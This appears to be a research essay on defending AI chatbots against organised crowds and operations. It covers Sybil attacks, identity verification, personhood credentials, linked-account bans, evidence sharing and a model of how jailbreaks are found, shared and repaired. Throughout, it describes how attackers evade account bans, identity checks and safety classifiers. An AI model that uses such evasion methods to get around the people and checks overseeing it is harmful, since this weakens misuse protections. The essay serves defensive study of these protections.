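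The price in the cheapest country that a provider accepts probably matters more than the average price across countries. The researchers found that prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by 12 and 15 percent in the month before national elections, and suggest that influence operations were buying local numbers. Users of those apps can see each other's numbers, so a foreign one would look suspicious. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can register an account in one country and use it in another. Chatbot users don't see each other's phone numbers either, so attackers can buy the cheapest number the provider accepts.

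Governments can raise these prices by regulating SIM cards. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but those operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

### Why somebody has to vouch for users

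Identity checks by text message, payment card or passport all depend on an outside organization that already knows something about the user. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that some such authority is practically unavoidable in a large system. Without one, a computer can prove directly that two strangers on a network are different computers only by giving them a task that one computer could not do alone. For example, it could send each a hard puzzle at the same time and see whether both answer quickly.

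Douceur found four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pose as 1,000 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- If the tests do not happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass them one after another and create as many identities as it likes.
- If participants accept newcomers whom enough existing members vouch for, a large enough group of attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of fake ones.
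- If participants do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak attacker can collect vouchers for several identities. With 1,000 honest participants and a rule that ten must vouch for each newcomer, it can get 100.

Preventing Sybil attacks without an authority would require participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same time, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions.

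An AI company controls its own accounts, so Douceur's proof does not mean that it must tolerate Sybil attacks. But it usually has to rely on phone companies, card issuers or governments to identify its customers. Douceur warns that systems which depend on such authorities can become insecure when the authority changes something for unrelated reasons. His 2002 example was a planned change to IP addresses that would have made them easier to obtain in bulk. Cheap virtual phone numbers, which businesses buy by the thousand for ordinary purposes, have similarly weakened phone verification.

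According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but Douceur offered no way to ensure each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check people manually or in person, which is expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

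### Identity checks at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both check some users' identities. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported the start of Anthropic's checks in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a user may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, and that organizations must also give a legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in some cases, such as when a user wants certain capabilities.

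A provider can ask for proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and cut off accounts that fail the check. This gives the provider an alternative to banning an account on suspicion. A legitimate customer can clear up a false alarm by showing a passport, while a reseller running 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 convincing identities. But a customer who has no acceptable document loses the account even if the suspicion was wrong.

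OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it may also ask users for a government ID and cannot make exceptions. It has required organizations to verify themselves before they can use its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expects this to tie each developer to a single organization. If it does, one willing person could not verify a series of shell companies.

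OpenAI uses stricter checks for people who want access to its models' more dangerous hacking capabilities. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a program meant to give defenders these capabilities while limiting misuse. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organization, experience and planned defensive work, and approval is not automatic. Individual members must also pass an identity check.

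An identity check at sign-up does not show who is using the account a month later. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online. An account with access to restricted capabilities would be worth much more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI has therefore required individual members of its program to use a hardware passkey, a login key stored on a physical device, since September 1, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one revert to standard access.

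A program like this can protect against a crowd better than a rate limit, because it reduces the number of people who can try an attack. Most readers of a forum can't use a jailbreak that works only on a restricted model. But one approved member could still run requests for everyone else. A passkey makes a login harder to share, but doesn't stop its owner from passing on questions and answers.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen identities

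Identity checks affect some people much more than others. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards from most countries, but not expired documents, temporary paper IDs, student cards or digital licenses. Someone with a current passport can pass in minutes, while a refugee with temporary papers or someone with only a digital license may be unable to pass.

People may also have good reasons not to give a chatbot company their names. A person asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a repressive government has more to lose from a leak than someone asking for a recipe. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by leaving the photos with its contractor, Persona. Anthropic's staff can view the records when they handle an appeal, but the company promises not to train models on them. Using a contractor doesn't remove the risk. In 2025, a breach involving an analytics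 company exposed OpenAI customers' names, email addresses and device data, though Axios does not mention identity documents.

The checks are also weakest against the attackers with the most resources. A stolen account has already passed them, and criminals can buy stolen documents or pay people to verify accounts with their own. In Anthropic's dating-app case, the operators hired gig workers for video calls, which Claude could not do, and mixed the workers' profiles with AI personas at a ratio of about one worker to three personas. Checking that every account belonged to a real person would not have excluded those workers.

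### Proving personhood without a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing their identity. The proposal came from 32 researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT, Harvard and other institutions, according to MIT Media Lab's *How “personhood credentials” could help prove you’re a human online*.

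An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that the credential is valid, without showing which one it is. The website can recognize a second attempt to register with the same credential but can't match its users with those of another website. An AI company could therefore limit each person to one account, and keep people it had banned from opening new ones, without learning anyone's name.

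Issuing one credential per person would directly address Sybil attacks, but the issuer would still have to check that nobody gets two, which is difficult. If a company accepted credentials from five issuers, one person might be able to open five accounts. People could also rent out their credentials, probably for more than the price of a 26-cent text message but perhaps not for enough to stop a large company. Credentials would have no effect on a crowd of real people, because each could truthfully prove they were human.

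Avoiding a central issuer has its own problem, which Mukherjee, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) call the Ghost Trilemma. They argue that a fully decentralized system cannot simultaneously verify that a user is a real human, is physically where they claim to be, and is not sharing or faking credentials.

Part of the difficulty is that the tests interfere with each other. A system can estimate a computer's location from how quickly it replies to several known points on the network, because signals take longer to travel farther. But a test for being human has to give people time to think, so the delay no longer reveals the distance. If the system runs the tests separately, it can't be sure that the person who passed one is at the computer that passed the other. Douceur found that checking for shared credentials is hard without an authority.

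Mukherjee and colleagues only sketch a proof, and acknowledge that the human elements may make a full proof difficult. Their argument mainly shows what people would have to give up to avoid a central authority, and it does not apply to a company willing to act as one. They also point out that detecting bots would not be enough, because trained staff run many disinformation accounts and sometimes take over the identities of activists who have died.

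### Banning one account or a whole operation

Banning a single account costs a group very little if it can replace the account. Suppose a group runs 3,500 accounts and the provider bans each one after a week. The group would have to replace 500 accounts a day, which would cost about $620 even at $1.24 per verification. Its work would continue because most of the accounts would be active at any time. The group would also learn from the bans which behavior leads to detection.

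If the provider instead links the accounts and bans them all on the same day, the group loses all its capacity. A group that can open only 500 accounts a day would need a week to recover. But this works only if the provider also finds the accounts the group is holding in reserve, such as Alibaba's second pool. Waiting to map the whole operation might have revealed that pool, but the first pool would have kept working in the meantime.

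Linking accounts can also reach people whom individual bans would miss. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the throwaway organizations along with accounts held directly by the operator's employees. No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app. The operation sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, so banning accounts one by one based on message content would probably have accomplished little.

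Mistakes are more serious when a provider bans a whole group instead of one customer, because wrongly linking accounts could remove every employee of a company or every student behind one university's network address. A provider should therefore require stronger evidence to link accounts than to review them, and should let each member of a banned group appeal separately.

### Testing a suspected group by slowing it down

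Khilar proposes a way to get better evidence before a ban. If several accounts belong to one operation and the provider slows some of them down, the operator may move their work to the others. Unconnected customers have no reason to do this. The provider can slow a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and check whether activity rises on other accounts in the same weeks.

Suppose the provider runs the test for four weeks and randomly chooses to slow the group in weeks 1 and 4. A second set of accounts, which it leaves alone, sends these numbers of requests on the suspicious subject:

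| Week | Suspected group | Requests from the other accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Slowed | 100 |
| 2 | Normal | 40 |
| 3 | Normal | 50 |
| 4 | Slowed | 110 |

The other accounts averaged 105 requests in the weeks when the provider slowed the group and 45 in the other weeks, a difference of 60. To see whether this could be luck, the provider calculates the difference for every schedule it might have chosen. There are 14 schedules, because each of the four weeks can be slow or normal and the test excludes the two in which every week is the same. Only the real schedule gives a difference as large as 60, so if the accounts were unconnected, the chance of a difference that large would be 1 in 14, or about 7 percent.

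That is weak evidence, but more weeks make the test stronger. Seven weeks allow 126 schedules, so the smallest possible chance falls below 1 percent. Khilar used 12 weeks, which allow 4,094.

This test has the advantage of working without knowledge of what normal traffic looks like. A slow-growing campaign can distort a detector that learns from past weeks, but it can't influence the provider's random choices. In 120 of Khilar's simulation runs, the other accounts did not react to the slowdown, and the test raised a false alarm in one of them, close to the target of 1 percent. When the detector had flagged about half of a campaign's 50 accounts, the test caught the campaign in every run where the campaign moved work to its remaining accounts. Campaigns that did not move their work escaped the test but lost 40 percent of their capacity.

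However, harmless teams can react to a slowdown in the same way as a campaign. Khilar simulated 20 accounts that shared a queue of legitimate work, so that when some slowed down, the others took over, as many businesses design their software to do. The test raised an alarm for these teams in 82 to 98 percent of runs. It correctly detected that the accounts were connected, but the connection was innocent.

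The test also harms legitimate users before it produces a result. Khilar estimates that the provider would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. The test takes twelve weeks, which is long enough for a distiller to collect a great deal of data. Shorter periods might speed it up, but Khilar did not try them. The method seems better suited to confirming a suspicion about a long-running operation than to finding new operations.

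Khilar also tried a milder version that looks for shared answers. In a small simulation, each answer came with one of four equally useful follow-up suggestions, chosen at random. If an account later asked a question that the model had suggested only to another account, the two were probably sharing answers. When a campaign used 10 percent of the suggestions, the method detected it within four weeks in 62 percent of runs. It never detected a campaign that used a fixed prompt, and its detection rate was the same for a harmless team that shared answers as for the campaign that shared them.

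### Sharing evidence between companies

The dating-app network divided its work among several AI providers. It used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest quick replies for the gig workers, and a third model for images. Anthropic saw what looked like a role-play service, while the company with the image model may have seen what looked like a customer who wanted profile pictures.

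Anthropic gave the other AI companies the details relevant to their models and sent Apple and Google information about the accounts that had published the apps. It also publicly released indicators that anyone could check, such as web domains, a network address and the apps' internal names. OpenAI had given Anthropic the tip that exposed the Kenyan influence operation. Both cases show that sharing information can alert companies to an operation they would otherwise have had little reason to suspect.

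Shared indicators do not stay useful for long. An operator can register a new domain in minutes, and the volunteers who fought raids on Twitch found that their lists of bots were always somewhat out of date. The dating-app developers also changed the names inside their code across more than 20 versions so that app stores would not connect them. Information about how an operation works, who supplies its accounts and who runs it should remain useful longer, but it takes more work to gather and often includes more personal data.

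Sharing lists of flagged customers can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a customer and others trust its list, that customer could lose access to several services and have to appeal to each. A flagged residential proxy address may belong to a household that doesn't know strangers are using its connection. Companies could reduce these risks by treating another company's report as a reason to investigate rather than grounds for a ban, and by sharing domains and payment patterns before they share conversations.

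### Choosing a defense

No study has tested all of these measures against the same group, so the table's comparisons are judgments based on separate cases and experiments. The last two rows cover measures based on what users ask. One is monitoring across accounts, which missed about a third of the campaigns in Brown and colleagues' main test, and the other is repairing the weakness that a jailbreak exploits.

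| Defense | Against sharing prompts | Against dividing labor | Against iterating together | Cost to ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit per account | Almost none, because a working prompt needs few requests | Weak if members have their own accounts | Slows each member but not a large group | Heavy users reach the limit |
| Phone verification | Almost none | Slightly raises the price of bulk accounts | Slightly raises the price of more attempts | Low for most people |
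| Government ID check | Weak against real people | Hinders suppliers of fake accounts, but not of stolen ones | Makes it harder to return after a ban | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without accepted documents |
| Trusted access | Strong, because few readers can use the prompt | Partial, because one member can serve the others | Strong, because few people can make attempts | Some legitimate researchers wait or get no access |
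| Personhood credential | Almost none | Strong against one operator posing as many people, unless people rent out credentials | Makes it harder to return after a ban | Less loss of privacy than an ID check, but some people may not qualify |
| Banning single accounts | Weak, because the prompt stays in circulation | Weak, because others take over the work | Weak if accounts are cheap | A mistake affects one person |
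| Banning a linked operation | Weak against unconnected readers | Strong if it includes suppliers and reserve accounts | Strong against a single operator | A mistake affects many people at once |
| Sharing evidence between companies | Helps others block a prompt before it spreads to them | Strong when the work is spread over several providers | Helps if the group moves to another provider | One company's mistake can spread to others |
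| Monitoring across accounts | Strong if the prompts stay similar | Partial, because unrelated-looking parts are hard to connect | Useful, because failed attempts add evidence | Less privacy, and false alarms |
| Repairing the weakness | Strong if the repair covers variants | Stops only the work that depended on the weakness | Partial, because the group can search again | More refusals of harmless requests |

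## What the cases share, and a threat model for organized crowds

The right defense depends on who is attacking, and the attackers in the documented cases differ a great deal. The table compares nine cases.

| Case | People or accounts | Leadership | What they shared | Division of labor | Speed | What exposed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown number of people | No known leader | One command | None seen | Instructions posted five minutes after the discovery | Public tweets |
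| Zoom raids, 2020 | 218 public calls for raids | Whoever posted the call, often a student | Links and passwords | Insiders gave access, strangers disrupted | First reply usually within ten minutes | Public calls |
| Twitch bot raids, 2021 | 1,583 accounts in 60 raids | Unclear | Hateful text | Possibly none, since one script could do it all | Usually within 16 seconds | Matching messages |
| ChatGPT jailbreaks, 2023 | 803 accounts | None | Prompts | Loose, with 28 long-term curators | Weeks to months between platforms | Public posts |
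| Storm-2139, 2024 | Unclear | Creators and providers ran the service | Stolen keys and a relay | Creators, providers and users | Not reported | Misuse of customers' keys |
| Internet Research Agency, 2015–2017 | 3,841 Twitter accounts | Paid managers | Themes and timing | Five types of account | Shifted effort within a day | Twitter linked the accounts |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Number not published | State-sponsored operators | Software that split up the work | People chose targets, Claude did most tasks | Several operations a second at peak | Sustained activity across sessions |
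| Alibaba's distillation, 2026 | More than 3,500 accounts at the daily peak | One company | One fixed prompt | Little among the accounts | Nearly 3 million requests a day at peak | The shared prompt |
| Moonshot's relay, 2026 | 5,380 accounts | One company | Customers' requests | Customers unknowingly wrote the prompts | About six requests per account per day | Not reported |

Most of these groups shared something that took little skill to use, such as a command, a password, a prompt or a stolen key. Repetition or public posting usually gave them away. A provider that judges each account separately would miss both signs. The table can include only groups that somebody caught, so it probably underrepresents careful ones.

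### Where one model would not fit

A Twitch raid does its damage within seconds, so a repair two days later doesn't help the streamer. The time until repair matters a great deal for a jailbreak prompt, because the prompt can stay useful for months.

Alibaba and Moonshot ran their campaigns centrally, so they did not depend on strangers discovering a method and passing it on. The important quantities for such a company are the number of requests it needs, the number each account can send, and the cost of replacing a banned account. In an attack on a chatbot that learns from its users, the important quantity is the attackers' share of the relevant training data.

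A crowd model is most useful when many people look for a way past a safeguard and some of them share what they find. Jailbreak forums and 4chan's image-making contests fit this description best.

### A model of searching and sharing

Suppose a crowd has *n* people, each with a chance *p* of finding a working attack on a given day. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds that day is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 people and a *p* of 0.001, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. One person working alone would need 1,000 days on average to find an attack, while the crowd would need about a day and a half. These numbers are only illustrative. Contests show how many attempts a success takes, but not how often members of a hostile forum succeed.

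The value of discovering a weakness depends on how many people learn of it and how long it keeps working. In a crowd of *n* members, let *s* be the share of the other members who learn of it, *d* the number of days before they do, and *R* the number of days until the provider repairs it. The finder has access for *R* days and each member who learns of it later has access for *R* − *d* days, so one discovery gives *R* + *s*(*n* − 1)(*R* − *d*) user-days of access. If the provider repairs the weakness before the others learn of it, only the finder benefits.

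| Who learns of the find | User-days if repair takes 2 days | User-days if repair takes 10 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else | 2 | 10 |
| 5% of the others, one day later | 52 | 460 |
| All the others, one day later | 1,001 | 9,001 |
| All the others, at once | 2,000 | 10,000 |

These totals are for a single find. Finds can overlap, and a second working attack adds little for people who already have one. If repairs took two days, at least one attack would be working on about 86 percent of days. If everyone shared their finds immediately, an average of about 865 of the 1,000 members would have access each day. If everyone kept their finds secret, the average would be two.

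Accounts matter in the model because the provider can ban them. Suppose it bans each account after ten days of failed attempts and nobody returns. This policy works well against a lone attacker, who has a 1 percent chance of finding an attack before the ban. But a crowd of 1,000 people would make 10,000 days of attempts and could expect to find about ten attacks. If members replace their banned accounts, they would use about 100 accounts for each attack they find. Verifying those 100 accounts would cost $26 in total at the average price of a US phone verification.

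### Copying, secrecy and repair

This example probably overstates how well a crowd searches, because people who copy each other try fewer different things. If the 1,000 members try only 100 distinct approaches a day, the chance of a find falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Many members may not search at all. In the data that Shen and colleagues collected, few members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak had posted a jailbreak. A more realistic model would use one number for the people who search and a larger one for those who might use what the searchers find.

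On the other hand, skill can make up for numbers. If ten people each have a 10 percent chance of success per day, the chance that at least one succeeds on a given day is 65 percent, about the same as for the thousand people in the example. Experts may do even better, and a large crowd might need only one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

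Knowing about an attack also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four entrants who answered all eight questions in its public contest needed at least three more hours of work to answer the last question after answering the other seven. A forum member who copied their method might need several hours to adapt it to each new question.

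Providers learn about an attack sooner when it is shared publicly, which can cancel much of the crowd's advantage. If 1,000 people learn of an attack at once and the provider blocks it after a day, they get 1,000 user-days of use. A private group of 20 gets 2,180 if its attack lasts 109 days, which is how long one set of Discord prompts stayed off public websites in 2023.

Research on software flaws gives some idea of how much publicity can increase attacks. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and after disclosure the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that attackers never use many of the flaws for which attack code is public.

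The time available for a repair also varies widely. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 3,164 software flaws with public attack code, in which the median time until that code appeared was 2 days but the mean was 91 days. Software companies have to wait for their customers to install a fix, whereas the provider of a hosted chatbot can change it for everyone at once, so a surge in attacks after publication should be shorter for a chatbot than for other software.

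In 2025, Anthropic expected to resolve many jailbreaks within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but thought fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months to fix. In one of its tests, training a classifier on variations of earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

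Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. In the crowd model, if each repair takes two days, 10 percent corresponds to the public finding a jailbreak about every 19 days. If repairs took ten days, the same rate of discovery would leave a jailbreak available on about 41 percent of days. The prediction therefore depends as much on fast repairs as on strong classifiers.

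Some evidence suggests that automated repair can keep up with public sharing. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. To imitate how prompts spread, they sampled some of the jailbreaks from a public website, favoring those with more net votes. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining the detector every week on its own judgments reduced the overall miss rate from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, and the retrained detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless requests.

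That result applies to slow changes in prompts that people wrote by hand. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, and they warn that retraining the detector on its own judgments fails against completely new attacks. They built a separate tool for those attacks. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a message, combines it with questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers. The tool missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some new ones that the detector missed.

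### Attackers who wait

An attacker might also save a jailbreak for a more capable model. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* describes this choice using the jailbreak's half-life *h*, the time it takes for its chance of still working to halve, and the time *τ* in which models double in capability. The value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit with each doubling. An attacker who waits *Δ* months can expect a value of 2^(−*Δ*/*h*) × (1 + *Δ*/*τ*), which is highest when *Δ* is *h*/ln 2 − *τ*. If *h*/ln 2 − *τ* is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

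The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, a jailbreak with a half-life of two months is worth using at once, while one with a half-life of a year is worth keeping for about 13 months. The model shows that waiting can be rational, but there is little direct evidence of how many attackers wait.

Anthropic thought a secret universal jailbreak was unlikely to help its owner for long, because the owner would have to find it well before bounty participants and people who post jailbreaks publicly. The two views differ mainly on how long a good jailbreak stays secret. A large public crowd makes it riskier to save a jailbreak for later, because someone else may find and publish the same weakness. Driving that crowd into private groups could therefore make secret jailbreaks last longer.

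### A safety case built around individual attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more complete way to estimate the danger. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

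The company first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Testers then try to get answers to these requests. Each tester's result is a curve showing how many requests they have gotten answered over time.

During this exercise, the company tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because repeated bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The company then combines the curves into an estimate of how much time attackers would spend evading the safeguards.

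Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this part of the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, it takes 60, and some people who would spend 20 days on the project will not spend that long.

The company uses this delay to estimate the risk, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by their average chance of success and the damage from each success. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to get the risk that the model adds.

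The company keeps testing after release and has to respond within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak becomes available. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a response within a month was fast enough. That margin depends on attackers needing a long time to complete their projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify when a few answers could cause serious harm.

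Their attacker is a "lone wolf" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They assume a fixed number of independent attempts each year. But Clymer and colleagues also expect outsiders to find and share jailbreaks after release, so they let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The hypothetical company also pays for reports and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A finished jailbreak that becomes public would therefore show up in the testers' results.

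The safety case does not cover people who work together before they have a finished jailbreak. Suppose one tester gets half the answers in 50 hours, and another gets the other half. Each tester's curve shows an unfinished jailbreak, although together they have all the answers. Members of a group can also limit the disruption from bans by having some people make the risky attempts while others keep clean accounts.

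The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. Publicity could attract more attackers, and in the formula, doubling the attempts doubles the risk. In its summary *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff helped write the safety case, expects more people to try to evade safeguards after release. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a company can choose cautious values. A company could adapt their method to crowds by adding curves for teams and letting the number of attempts rise after a jailbreak becomes public.

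### Changes to testing and defense

The most useful new test would compare teams with individuals. A company could recruit 100 testers with similar experience and have half work alone while the other half share notes in teams of five. If both halves spend the same number of hours, the company can compare how soon each finds a working attack and how many different weaknesses each finds. This would show whether cooperation helps people search or mostly leads them to repeat each other's ideas. The company should also give each working attack to people who did not develop it and record how long they take to use it.

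Providers should measure spread and repair time for real incidents too. CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks partly by "diffusion," meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce them. The scale runs from a single sophisticated team, through groups that share methods, to an openly published prompt. For each incident, a provider could record when it first saw the attack, when the attack became public, how many accounts used it, and when a repair blocked both the original and its variants.

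How long an attack remained usable matters more than how long the fix took to write. Anthropic announced its classifier against the technique described in the Amazon report 18 days after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, but the public could not use the technique on the model while it was offline.

Limits should apply to an operation as well as to each account. If a provider has good evidence that 500 accounts belong to one customer, it can give them a shared allowance, so opening another account brings no extra capacity. Unconnected people who copied the same prompt are not one operation, and under a shared limit each would lose capacity because of the others' requests.

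Finally, anyone who reports how well a detector works should say what share of the accounts were hostile. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of hostile accounts and 1 percent of harmless ones.

| Accounts tested | Hostile accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 hostile, 500 harmless | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 50 hostile, 99,950 harmless | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |

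The detector is equally accurate in both rows, but almost everyone it flags in the second is innocent. Detectors that look for groups also encounter more harmless groups as the population grows, as in Khilar's tests.

A report should also state how many independent periods the test covered. In one experiment, Khilar found no false alarms in 960 samples of ordinary traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks. Samples from the same week resemble each other, so the true rate could have been as high as about 12 percent. Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice as many false alarms as they aim for.

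### The case against modeling crowds

In some areas, people acting independently may cause most of the harm. The surge of sexualized Grok images around New Year 2026 probably needed no organizers, so looking for them would have been a poor use of X's time. The worst outcome that Clymer and colleagues consider also needs only one person with a working jailbreak. A crowd may supply that jailbreak, but the number of people who have it is a poor guide to how many would try to build a weapon.

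The model is also easy to manipulate. Nobody knows *n* or *p* for most forums, and a company that wants to justify stricter monitoring could count every reader as an attacker. For r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2023, that would have meant counting all 13,500 members instead of the 183 accounts that had posted a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious estimates can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Overestimating a crowd can also burden its members.

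The most serious objection is that thinking in terms of groups encourages suspicion of ordinary communities, such as students with the same homework or curious readers of a jailbreak forum. A provider that treats membership or similarity as evidence of bad intent will punish people for whom they know and what they read. Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries can leak private information in new ways, and recommends human review before any enforcement.

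This objection is much stronger against some uses of the model than others. A company can test with teams, repair weaknesses faster and report detection figures more honestly without investigating any forum member. But shared limits and cross-account monitoring require it to connect people's activity, and a calculation about a hypothetical crowd doesn't justify that. The company should first have evidence of an actual operation, such as a common payment method or traffic that moves between accounts after a ban.
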